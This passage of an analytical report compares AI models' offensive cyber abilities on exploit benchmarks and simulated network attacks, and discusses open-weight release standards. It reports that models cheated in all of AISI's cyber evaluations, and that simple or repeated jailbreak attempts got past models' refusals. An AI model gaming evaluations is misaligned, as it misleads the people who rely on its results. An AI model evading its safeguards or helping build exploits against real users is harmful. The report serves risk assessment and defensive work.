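- A successful grade proves that the exploit had the required effect, but someone has to check the code to confirm that it used the intended flaw.

Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 often drew on memorised code when looking for flaws, which Pogorelec reports, makes the concern about training data more serious.

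### ExploitGym and the value of extra time

ExploitGym is larger and broader than ExploitBench. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model is given an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, so the test begins partway up ExploitBench's ladder. ExploitGym records only success or failure.

*China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* (CNA) reports Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, and My Big Plunge reports Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2.

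| Model | Tasks completed in two hours | Tasks completed in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 |
| Mythos 5 | 181 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many tasks as its predecessor under both time limits. The extra four hours added 25 tasks for GLM-5.3 but 66 for Mythos 5, a closed model. In Z.ai's own ExploitBench comparison, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

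No outside evaluator had verified the ExploitGym figures when Z.ai published them. Lee and Brumley object to comparing models under time limits, because some models took about eight times as many turns as others under a two-hour limit on ExploitGym. Z.ai's time limits also favour faster models, though this should matter less when comparing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which share a base model.

### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

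Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. They also reported that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards.

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), compared with 56 of 410 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

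If every attempt were independent, the standard error of each rate *p* would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/410), or about 1.6 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Mythos Preview. The standard error of the difference would be √(1.6² + 1.7²), or about 2.3 points. The observed gap is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the gap runs from a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview to a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3.

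The 410 attempts probably aren't independent, because they cover only 41 tasks, with ten attempts at each. In the extreme case, where a model always or never succeeds on a given flaw, ten attempts would provide no more information than one about how it would do on other flaws. The standard error of the difference would then be √10 times larger, or about 7.4 points. For predicting performance on other V8 flaws, the standard error is probably between 2.3 and 7.4 points. Testing both models on the same flaws reduces the uncertainty a little, because an unusually easy set would raise both scores.

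Anthropic also used an internal benchmark called Binary Exploitation. GLM-5.3 achieved control-flow hijacks in 4% of 100 randomly selected tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. The difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is very weak evidence about which model is better.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none of those tasks. Tom's Hardware reports the same for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Even four successes against zero is weak evidence of a difference, because if two equally good models attempted 100 tasks each and had four successes between them, one model would get all four about 12% of the time. ExploitBench gives much stronger evidence of GLM-5.3's lead over the other open models.

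Anthropic competes with Z.ai and, according to Tom's Hardware, is preparing to sell shares to the public while calling for tighter regulation. It benefits if governments and customers come to see freely available models as dangerous, but it gains less from announcing that a cheaper rival nearly matches a model it had considered too capable for general release. Checking whether other people get similar numbers is more useful than weighing these incentives.

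GLM-5.3 produced seven complete exploits in Japan AISI's 41 attempts, a rate of 17%, which is consistent with Anthropic's 12% given how few attempts there were. Mythos Preview's results are harder to reconcile. In Lee and Brumley's tests, it achieved code execution on 18 of 41 flaws, usually in at least two of three runs, which implies a success rate of at least 23% across all its runs. Anthropic measured 13.7%. Anthropic may have used a smaller budget or a stricter definition of a complete exploit, and Mythos Preview may gain more than GLM-5.3 from a larger budget, as Mythos 5 did on ExploitGym.

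CAISI's score supports the closer match. A blog post, also titled *ExploitBench* (2026), lists mean scores of 9.90 and 9.55 out of 16 for Mythos Preview on the public leaderboard in May. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8. But CAISI took the best of three runs, and the leaderboard figures may be averages over single runs. In that case, the comparison would favour GLM-5.3. The evidence is good that GLM-5.3 has reached the same general level as Mythos Preview, but it is too weak to call them equal.

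### What experts built with GLM-5.3

Benchmarks measure what a model does alone on a fixed set of flaws. Anthropic also had security researchers work with GLM-5.3 in isolated environments on the kind of software attackers target. Kumari describes sessions on several types of target.

In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit. If someone visited a malicious page, the exploit could read any file on their computer. This goes further than ExploitBench because the model had to find the flaws itself and the exploit could read files outside the engine. The researchers also used the model to find exploitable flaws in software on network-connected devices and in wireless and graphics drivers, which let an operating system control hardware.

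Another trial used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model in the same series. The model received public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known flaw, and combined the two flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

The trials are strong evidence that GLM-5.3 can help with serious attacks on real software, but much weaker evidence of how often it succeeds. Experts chose the targets and could recognise a promising lead, and the $20.40 price covers one successful session, excluding whatever an attacker would spend on failures. A beginner might well need far more than 20 minutes, or never notice that the model had gone wrong.

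The research group Epoch AI tested a more specific threat, in which an attacker uses a newly published security fix to build an exploit before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues published the study on 29 October, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises it. GLM-5.3 turned fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These were "one-click" exploits, which require the victim to take a single action such as opening a link.

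Epoch's cost per exploit is about 50 times that of the GLM-5.3-Flash trial. The two figures cover different models and targets, so the ratio doesn't measure the relative difficulty of attacking Firefox and Chrome. Together they suggest that an expert with an open model can get some browser exploits for between tens of dollars and about a thousand dollars each.

### The gap between a fix and its installation

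The patch gap is the delay between the publication of a fix and its installation. An open-source project such as Firefox often publishes corrected code before it ships a release that includes it. Users then have to install that release, and companies may first test that it doesn't break anything.

A software fix can help attackers until all users have installed it. Comparing the old code with the new narrows the search for the flaw, and an attacker who builds an exploit quickly enough can use it against anyone still running the old version, without having to find a new flaw. ExploitBench also tests this kind of work, since it gives the model the fix for every flaw.

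Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* explains that a shortage of people skilled in reverse engineering used to slow the development of exploits for N-days, which are flaws that already have a public fix. Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview built eight working code-execution exploits on its own. Given 21 Windows kernel fixes but no source code, it built eight complete attacks that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the system.

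Anthropic found that its publicly available models could also build exploits from fixes when it turned their safeguards off, though they built fewer than Mythos Preview did. Epoch found that an open-weight model can do this too. Mozilla had not yet released the fixes in Epoch's study, so even a Firefox user who installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed. Only Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix's code and releasing the update. Users and companies can reduce their exposure after that by installing updates faster.

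Companies rarely have enough staff to install every fix at once, so they usually rank flaws by severity and by evidence that attackers are using them. Japan AISI proposes that they also consider whether an AI model built an exploit for the flaw during testing. It has not yet tested whether this would improve the ranking, and it warns against postponing a fix just because a model failed to build an exploit. An attacker can give an open model better tools, more information and more attempts than the evaluator did.

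## Results on multi-stage attacks in simulated networks

Open-weight models still do worse on long attacks than on short tasks, but they now complete some long attacks. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones (TLO), UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.3 later finished three of 13 scenarios in a private benchmark from Irregular. The best closed models finish such attacks far more often, and two of them have taken over a simulated network that AISI had hardened.

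### Why a long attack is harder than its parts

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task ends when the model has the flag, whereas a cyber range is a series of steps that depend on earlier ones. A password found on one machine may open another machine many commands later, so the model has to record it and work out where it is useful. The model also has to notice when a plan has failed. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, and AISI built its ranges to find out whether models could chain those skills together.

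Small differences in reliability matter much more over a long chain of steps. If a model gets past each step with probability *p*, and the run ends at the first step it can't get past, its chance of completing 32 steps is *p*^32. A model that gets past 95% of steps finishes 19% of its runs, and one that gets past 98% finishes 52%. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how two models with similar scores on short tasks can get very different results on a simulated network.

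### Results on The Last Ones

TLO has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and begins once the attacker has access to the network. In TechInformed's outline, the model must survey the network, exploit a web application, steal credentials and move between machines. Later it must reverse-engineer software and compromise the system that builds the company's own programs before copying out data.

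AISI normally gives each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The table combines results that AISI published between April and July 2026, some jointly with CAISI. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Model | Weights | Average step reached | Completed attempts | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
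| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None reported | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | None reported | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 | under 1%–45% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | – | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Closed | – | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
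| Leading US models, July | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the most capable | 26–88% and 35–93% |

Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the result for the newer one from AISI's May post. Digital Watch reports the GPT-5.5 result. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got furthest on average in AISI's July comparison, followed by Claude Mythos 5.

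DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly, falling short of Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest closed models in cyber even when Anthropic released it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, but it treats range results as weaker evidence than results from its short tasks because it has few ranges.

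Kimi K3 got one step further on average than Opus 4.6, the model for which Anthropic added cyber safeguards in February. It also completed the range once, which Opus 4.6 had not done in ten attempts. Both differences are too small to show that Kimi K3 is better, but they make it reasonable to treat the two models as roughly level on TLO.

The averages include both completed and unfinished attempts. Kimi K3's ten attempts covered about 170 steps in total. The one completed attempt accounts for 32 of those, so the other nine reached step 15 on average. By the same calculation, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's seven unfinished attempts reached about step 18 on average. Mythos Preview's five-step lead in the overall average therefore comes mostly from completing the range more often, and partly from getting further in unfinished attempts.

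AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no evaluation of GLM-5.3, the open model with the best results at building exploits. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is therefore the best published open-weight result on TLO, but other open models may be able to do better.

### How much one success in ten attempts shows

The ranges for Kimi K3 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint overlap so much that completed attempts alone can't show which model is better. If two equally good models completed four of 20 attempts between them, one model would have at least three of the four about 58% of the time.

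The gap to the best closed models is much harder to explain by chance. If two equally good models had a combined eight completions in 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 2% of the time. The rise from three to six completions between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints is weaker evidence of a real improvement, since chance would produce a difference at least that large about 37% of the time.

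An attacker who can retry after a failure cares about how many attempts it takes to succeed once. For a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs about five attempts at a true completion rate of 45%, 29 at 10%, and about 300 at 1%. The results of the ten attempts with Kimi K3 are compatible with all three rates.

Repeated attempts would not necessarily be expensive. UK AISI and CAISI gave no cost for Kimi K3, but even at AISI's estimate of about $85 for a full run with Opus 4.6, 29 attempts would cost about $2,500. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 39 times for the cost of one run with GLM-5.2, but repetition only helps if some attempts reach the end, and AISI has not reported any V4 Pro attempts that did.

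The token limit also affects these results. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget. GLM-5.2 stalled well before the end, so more tokens alone might help it less.

A model could also have taken a shortcut in an attempt it completed. AISI announced in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to read the record of a rare success before treating it as proof of skill, particularly when it is the model's only success.

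### Missing skill or missing endurance

GLM-5.2 may have stalled at step 11 because it lacks a skill that the next step requires. Or it may have the skill but lose track of its earlier findings and its goal. AISI points out that a record of how far each run got isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Some evidence suggests that open-weight models have trouble sustaining long attacks. GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but stops about five steps earlier on TLO. Irregular saw a similar pattern in its own long scenarios, where the model often surveyed the target or completed an early exploit but then failed to build on it. In a later assessment of Kimi K3, Irregular attributed the remaining gap between open and closed models more to reliability and efficiency over long operations than to basic security knowledge.

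GLM-5.2 may lack a skill that TLO requires. The later steps need more specialist knowledge, and an average over 70 short tasks can easily hide a weakness in one specialty. If Kimi K3's completed attempt was genuine, that model can do everything the route requires at least some of the time, so its nine failures more likely reflect inconsistency than complete ignorance of some technique.

Evaluators could test whether a model stalls because the run is long or because it lacks a skill by starting a fresh run at the step where it usually stalls, with all the credentials and notes it should have collected by then. If the model continues from there, the length of the run was probably the problem. If it gets stuck again, it probably lacks the skill.

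Whether a model fails from poor endurance or a lack of specialist knowledge matters for misuse, because an attacker can compensate for poor endurance fairly easily. A better harness can keep notes and remind the model of its goal, and a person can check on the run every hour or so. Filling a gap in specialist knowledge takes an expert, another model or further training. TLO measures only what a model does alone, so an attacker who helps at the right moment may get much further than step 11 with GLM-5.2.

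### Irregular's CyScenarioBench

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests models on long attack scenarios, providing a measurement independent of AISI's ranges. The scenarios draw on real incidents and use attack trees, which map the possible routes through an attack, what the attacker needs before each step, and how the steps depend on each other. The model has to choose a route and recover when one fails.

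At the end of 2025, every model with published results scored zero. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model performed strongly on single tasks but completed no scenario, and suggested that it couldn't reliably chain techniques without human guidance. GPT-5.3-Codex also completed none. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of it allowed web search and up to 1,000 tool calls per run, so a very tight limit is unlikely to explain the failure.

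| Model | Weights | CyScenarioBench result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Closed | No scenario completed |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | No scenario completed |
| Kimi K3 | Open | First verified success by an open-weight model |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 3 of 13 scenarios completed at least once |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 27% average success rate |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 9 of 10 scenarios completed at least once; 59% average success rate |

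Irregular judged Kimi K3 substantially more reliable over long sessions than any open model it had tested before. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at interpreting tool output and recovering from failed approaches. Irregular doesn't report the number of scenarios or attempts, so one verified success could be anything from a rare result to a fairly regular one.

Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 tasks. In the three scenarios it completed, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, found other routes through the network when needed, and coordinated work on several machines. It also wrote its own tools and repaired them when they failed. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model.

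The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares GLM-5.3, which completed three of 13 scenarios, with GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten, and notes that the tests were not identical. The exact gap is therefore uncertain, but the scenarios would have to differ greatly to change the ranking. Even if all ten of Astra's scenarios were among the 13 and included all three of GLM-5.3's successes, GLM-5.3 would have completed only three of the ten.

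Both counts also include any scenario completed at least once, however many attempts failed. If GLM-5.3 succeeded in every attempt at the three scenarios it completed, its average success rate would be 23%. If it succeeded in only one of five attempts at each, the average would be below 5%. Even 23% is slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 27% and well below Astra's 59%, although these averages may also come from different scenarios.

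Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have nevertheless done something on this benchmark that GPT-5.3-Codex did not, so it is harder to dismiss their long-attack results as far below the level at which OpenAI first added safeguards. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular may have changed the scenarios and its harness between February and October. OpenAI also based its High rating partly on a different set of simulated networks, on which GPT-5.3-Codex did well.

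Outsiders can't run CyScenarioBench to settle such questions. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes Irregular's tests as proprietary. But keeping the scenarios private makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. Irregular's finding on memorised code makes that exposure a greater concern for GLM-5.3.

### FrontierCyber and open-ended research

FrontierCyber is the hardest of Irregular's suites and doesn't use simulated networks. The model gets current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and an objective that an evaluator can verify. Nobody has planted a flaw or prepared an attack route. Some challenges require the model to find a new vulnerability, while others require it to exploit a known one in a realistic setup.

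Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 solved any of these challenges. Irregular reports that GLM-5.2 read source code, built tools and followed up odd behaviour in the targets, but did not turn this work into a complete result. Kimi K3 also made meaningful progress but produced no verified solution. Pogorelec's account of the GLM-5.3 tests includes no FrontierCyber score.

Closed models solve some of the challenges. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

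| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the challenges Irregular had labeled hard in advance than on those it had labeled medium, so the labels are at best a rough guide to difficulty. While solving the challenges, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

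The scores of zero show that the open models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were not reliable independent researchers in these tests, but a human expert might still have been able to finish what they started. Anthropic's researchers built browser exploits with GLM-5.3 in expert sessions, which suggests that this kind of help can matter a great deal.

### AISI's industrial and hardened ranges

Cooling Tower is AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed to complete it, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that no earlier model had done so. The Cooling Tower results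 are better evidence of improvement between the two checkpoints than their TLO results.

By then AISI had already warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models. It spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has separate networks for office work, administration and research, along with protections such as encrypted internal traffic and automated security software on its machines. The goal was to gain administrator control of the research network, and AISI planted no route to it.

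Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

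GPT-5.6 Sol made no successful attack on Zero Energy, although it had the best average on TLO in July. That average was about 11 steps beyond Kimi K3's if it was close to the average for the leading US models. An open model that occasionally completes TLO would therefore very probably fail on Zero Energy too, though AISI's published results cover only the three OpenAI models.

The successful attacks were inexpensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost and time of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

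Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. An error in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, although they had no login credentials. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. AISI plans to fix the error and test models from both outside and inside the network. Until then, these results are good evidence of how well models move through a hardened network, but only weak evidence of how well they get into one.

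### Attacks on networks with defenders

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's completed attempt that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial network access. These conditions exclude two difficult parts of a real attack, getting in and staying unnoticed.

Because nobody defends TLO, a model can scan every machine, try passwords and repeat failed attacks freely. On a monitored network, the same behaviour would generate alerts, and someone might disconnect the machine or reset the stolen passwords. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The attack would avoid being stopped 19% of the time, so a model that completes 10% of its attempts on an undefended network would complete about 2% on this one. The 5% is an assumption, and real defenders range from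 an attentive team to nobody. Retries would also be less useful, because a failed attempt warns the defenders.

Closed models have hardly improved at evading security controls. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%, while GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 53% in February. Irregular may have changed some of the tasks between these tests. Even so, the scores are a good reason not to assume that progress on undefended ranges carries over to defended networks, for closed or open models. Irregular's Kimi K3 assessment gives no evasion score.

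Zero Energy doesn't settle the question either, because it had automated security software but no security team watching for attacks or responding to them. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. The best published open-weight results are much weaker than Astra's. But an organisation with old software and nobody monitoring its network has less protection than Zero Energy did, and may be more similar to TLO.

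## What open-weight developers tested and which safeguards they shipped

Two reports from 2026 show how developers justify releasing an open-weight model. Both rate the cyber risk as low, largely because comparable models were already free to download, and neither covers a model that was the most capable open-weight model. Z.ai published benchmark scores for a much stronger model, GLM-5.3, and held back the weights for about two weeks before releasing them. GLM-5.3 and three other Chinese models refused many openly harmful requests, but they seldom refused when evaluators simply assigned them offensive cyber tasks.

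### Meta's tests of a small coding model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and analysing code. Meta's work in this area goes back to 2023, when it published CyberSecEval, a benchmark of how often models wrote insecure code and how readily they helped with attacks. For CWM, it looked for the skills needed to bring about either of two outcomes that its risk framework defines:

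- **Cyber 1:** a model takes over a company-sized network on its own, from start to finish, although the network follows best security practice.
- **Cyber 2:** a model finds critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can find and patch them.

Meta ran the same tests on three open-weight models from 2025. In the hands-on tests, each model could use a command line and Python, and had ten attempts at each task, of up to 15 minutes each. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

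| Test | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hacking | 63.6% | 61.4% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Cybench puzzles solved, out of 40 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Hack The Box machines taken over, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of steps completed on those machines | 41.0% | 41.9% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Private exploit-building tasks solved, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

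Meta tested the models on machines from Hack The Box, a training site where people practise hacking. It told the models what types of vulnerability each machine had. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it that step's result and let it try the next one. No model took over a machine even with this help.

Meta rated CWM's risk "moderate" and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase cyber risk meaningfully beyond that of existing open models. This conclusion is reasonable because CWM was no better than its peers and, by the time of the report in May 2026, had stronger competitors, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April.

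The scores are less useful for measuring how close these models are to Cyber 1 or Cyber 2. In Meta's test, gpt-oss solved 11 of 40 Cybench puzzles (27.5%), but CAISI had measured 49.5% in 2025. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes explained how to solve a puzzle without attempting it, possibly as a form of refusal. The basic tools may also have held the models back. A test that holds every model back to a similar degree can still rank them, but it will underestimate what each can do.

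### Testing the worst version of a model

Meta tested CWM as released, without further training to make it better at hacking or more willing to help. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for an open model, because one expert can modify the weights and publish the result for everyone else.

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained the model further to be as capable as possible in cyber and biology, and concluded that even this version stayed below its High capability level. This kind of worst-case test is more relevant than a test of the released version because others can also train open weights further, but the result depends on the tester's skill and data. Others may later produce a more capable version, since the weights stay public for years and training methods improve.

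Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, so GLM-5.3 shows how much capability additional training can add. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff, data or computers, but anyone deciding whether to release GLM-5.2 based only on its own scores would have missed most of what its weights made possible.

Meta says it intends to explore such training in future evaluations of open models.

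### Reflection AI's rating for Beam

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers the US company's first open-weight model. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and its weights are licensed under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification.

Reflection AI's main cyber test used 50 private challenges from Irregular, 40 of them short technical tasks and 10 from the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Each model could issue up to 1,000 commands and had to retrieve a flag without human help.

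| Difficulty | Challenges | Beam | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 solved | Most solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | About half solved | Mostly half to two-thirds |
| Hard | 14 | Second-highest number solved | 1 to 6 solved |
| Expert | 1 | Not solved | One model solved it |

The two strongest models solved 31 challenges each. Beam's results by difficulty imply a total of at most about 26, which puts it ahead of the other Western open models but behind the leading open ones.

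Reflection AI writes that Beam "reliably handles routine, well-scoped exploitation", but the model failed five of the 14 easy challenges, even though it did better than most models on the hard ones. Refusals could explain this pattern, and so could a poor fit with the company's harness, which Reflection AI had not tuned for security work. If refusals were the cause, someone who removed them would have a more capable model than the scores suggest.

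Irregular also ran its own evaluation, in which Beam's average success rates on short tasks ranged from 43% to 60% across categories, and it completed none of the long scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks, and that "in its tested form" it did not materially change the threat. This conclusion does not cover what further training could add.

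Reflection AI rated its model's cyber risk "Limited". Under its framework, this means the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. The company also cited the ways open release benefits defenders.

Beam's safeguards include training to refuse harmful cyber requests. Reflection AI also says it kept operational hacking material, such as malware code and collections of exploits, out of the training data. But elsewhere its report lists filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and describes filters for individual harms as future work, so it's unclear how thoroughly the company filtered out hacking material. Filtering matters because a model that never learned a skill is harder to misuse than one trained not to show it, though someone with the weights could still try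 to teach it.

The security company Gray Swan tested the refusals with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each of 100 cyber scenarios. Single attempts rarely succeeded, but with repeated attempts the attacker could still get past the refusals in most scenarios in several areas, including cyber.

### Apertus and the developers that published less

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, a pair of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. The larger model has 70 billion parameters. The project tested the models by hand on nine subjects, including offensive cybersecurity, before release. Community and external evaluators also assessed them.

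Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the final Apertus models. This gives Xu and colleagues a record of who agreed and a way to send those users updates. The policy can't prevent misuse by anyone who agrees dishonestly or gets a copy from someone else, and the Apache 2.0 licence allows users to share copies.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the clearest example of a model released without published results for cyber ability or safeguards. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported neither, although GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. Z.ai did publish cyber scores for GLM-5.3, and Moonshot AI has reported CyberGym results. These scores are useful, but a risk assessment would also include what result would have stopped the release.

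### Two standards for deciding on a release

An absolute standard sets a level of ability at which the developer must act, whatever other models can do. OpenAI's High and Critical levels work this way. Under a relative standard, the developer judges whether a release would add materially to the risk from models that people can already download.

Meta defines Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 in absolute terms but relies heavily on comparisons with other models. Reflection AI includes the comparison in its definitions. It would rate a model "Critical" only if the model contributed decisively to severe harm in a way that a released open model, or a closed model without robust safeguards, could not have. A very dangerous model could therefore avoid the rating if an equally dangerous one was already available.

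CWM and Beam would have been easy to judge under either standard, because they trailed other open models and neither came close to carrying out a long attack on its own. The standards lead to different conclusions about a model that surpasses earlier open models, as GLM-5.3 did.

### How small steps can raise the baseline

The ExploitBench scores of three successive open-weight models show the weakness of a purely relative standard.

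| Model | Score | Increase over the best earlier open model here | Increase since GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 8 points | 8 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 22 points | 30 points |

Suppose developers agreed that an increase of more than 25 points over the baseline was material. Kimi K3 would pass, and so would GLM-5.3, because Kimi K3 would by then be the baseline. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights 18 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Without that release, GLM-5.3 would have failed with an increase of 30 points, even though it would have been no more capable.

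A stricter limit of 10 points would stop GLM-5.3 but still allow smaller increases. Seven releases that each added 8 points would take open models from 24% to 80%, above the July average of about 76% for the leading US models. The result can also depend on who measured the baseline. CAISI alone scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, while UK AISI and CAISI later scored it at 24%. Kimi K3 would fail the 10-point limit only if the baseline were 21.4%.

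Equal increases in score are not necessarily equally dangerous. Kimi K3 gained its 8 points without building a complete exploit, but GLM-5.3 built several, and the score understates how much that matters to an attacker.

The limits in this example are hypothetical, and the three developers are not known to have used them, but the baseline did rise. In November, Reflection AI compared Beam with open models including GLM-5.3, which had come close to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April. By then, a developer using the relative standard could have argued that an open model of similar ability added little.

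Developers could fix the baseline on a particular date and measure every later model against it. If GLM-5.2 were the permanent baseline and the limit were 25 points above it, any model scoring above 49% would fail. That would effectively be an absolute threshold, which someone would still have to justify.

### If an equal model is already public

Supporters of the relative standard have a strong reply: if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another protects nobody and deprives defenders and researchers of a useful tool. A commentary in Lawfare goes further and calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a world where everyone can run a Mythos 5-level model on a desktop computer, and should focus on improving the security of government and private systems.

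Two models with the same score are rarely duplicates, though the reply is right about those that are. One model may find flaws that the other misses, or be cheaper to run. Reflection AI says Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class.

The argument also doesn't apply to the first model to reach a new level of capability, because no comparable model is public yet. Even if another developer is likely to catch up within months, delaying release gives defenders that time to find and fix flaws. A relative standard is therefore more convincing for models like CWM and Beam than for the most capable open-weight model.

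### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Axios reports that the company let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model's skill at building exploits then grew beyond what Z.ai had aimed for.

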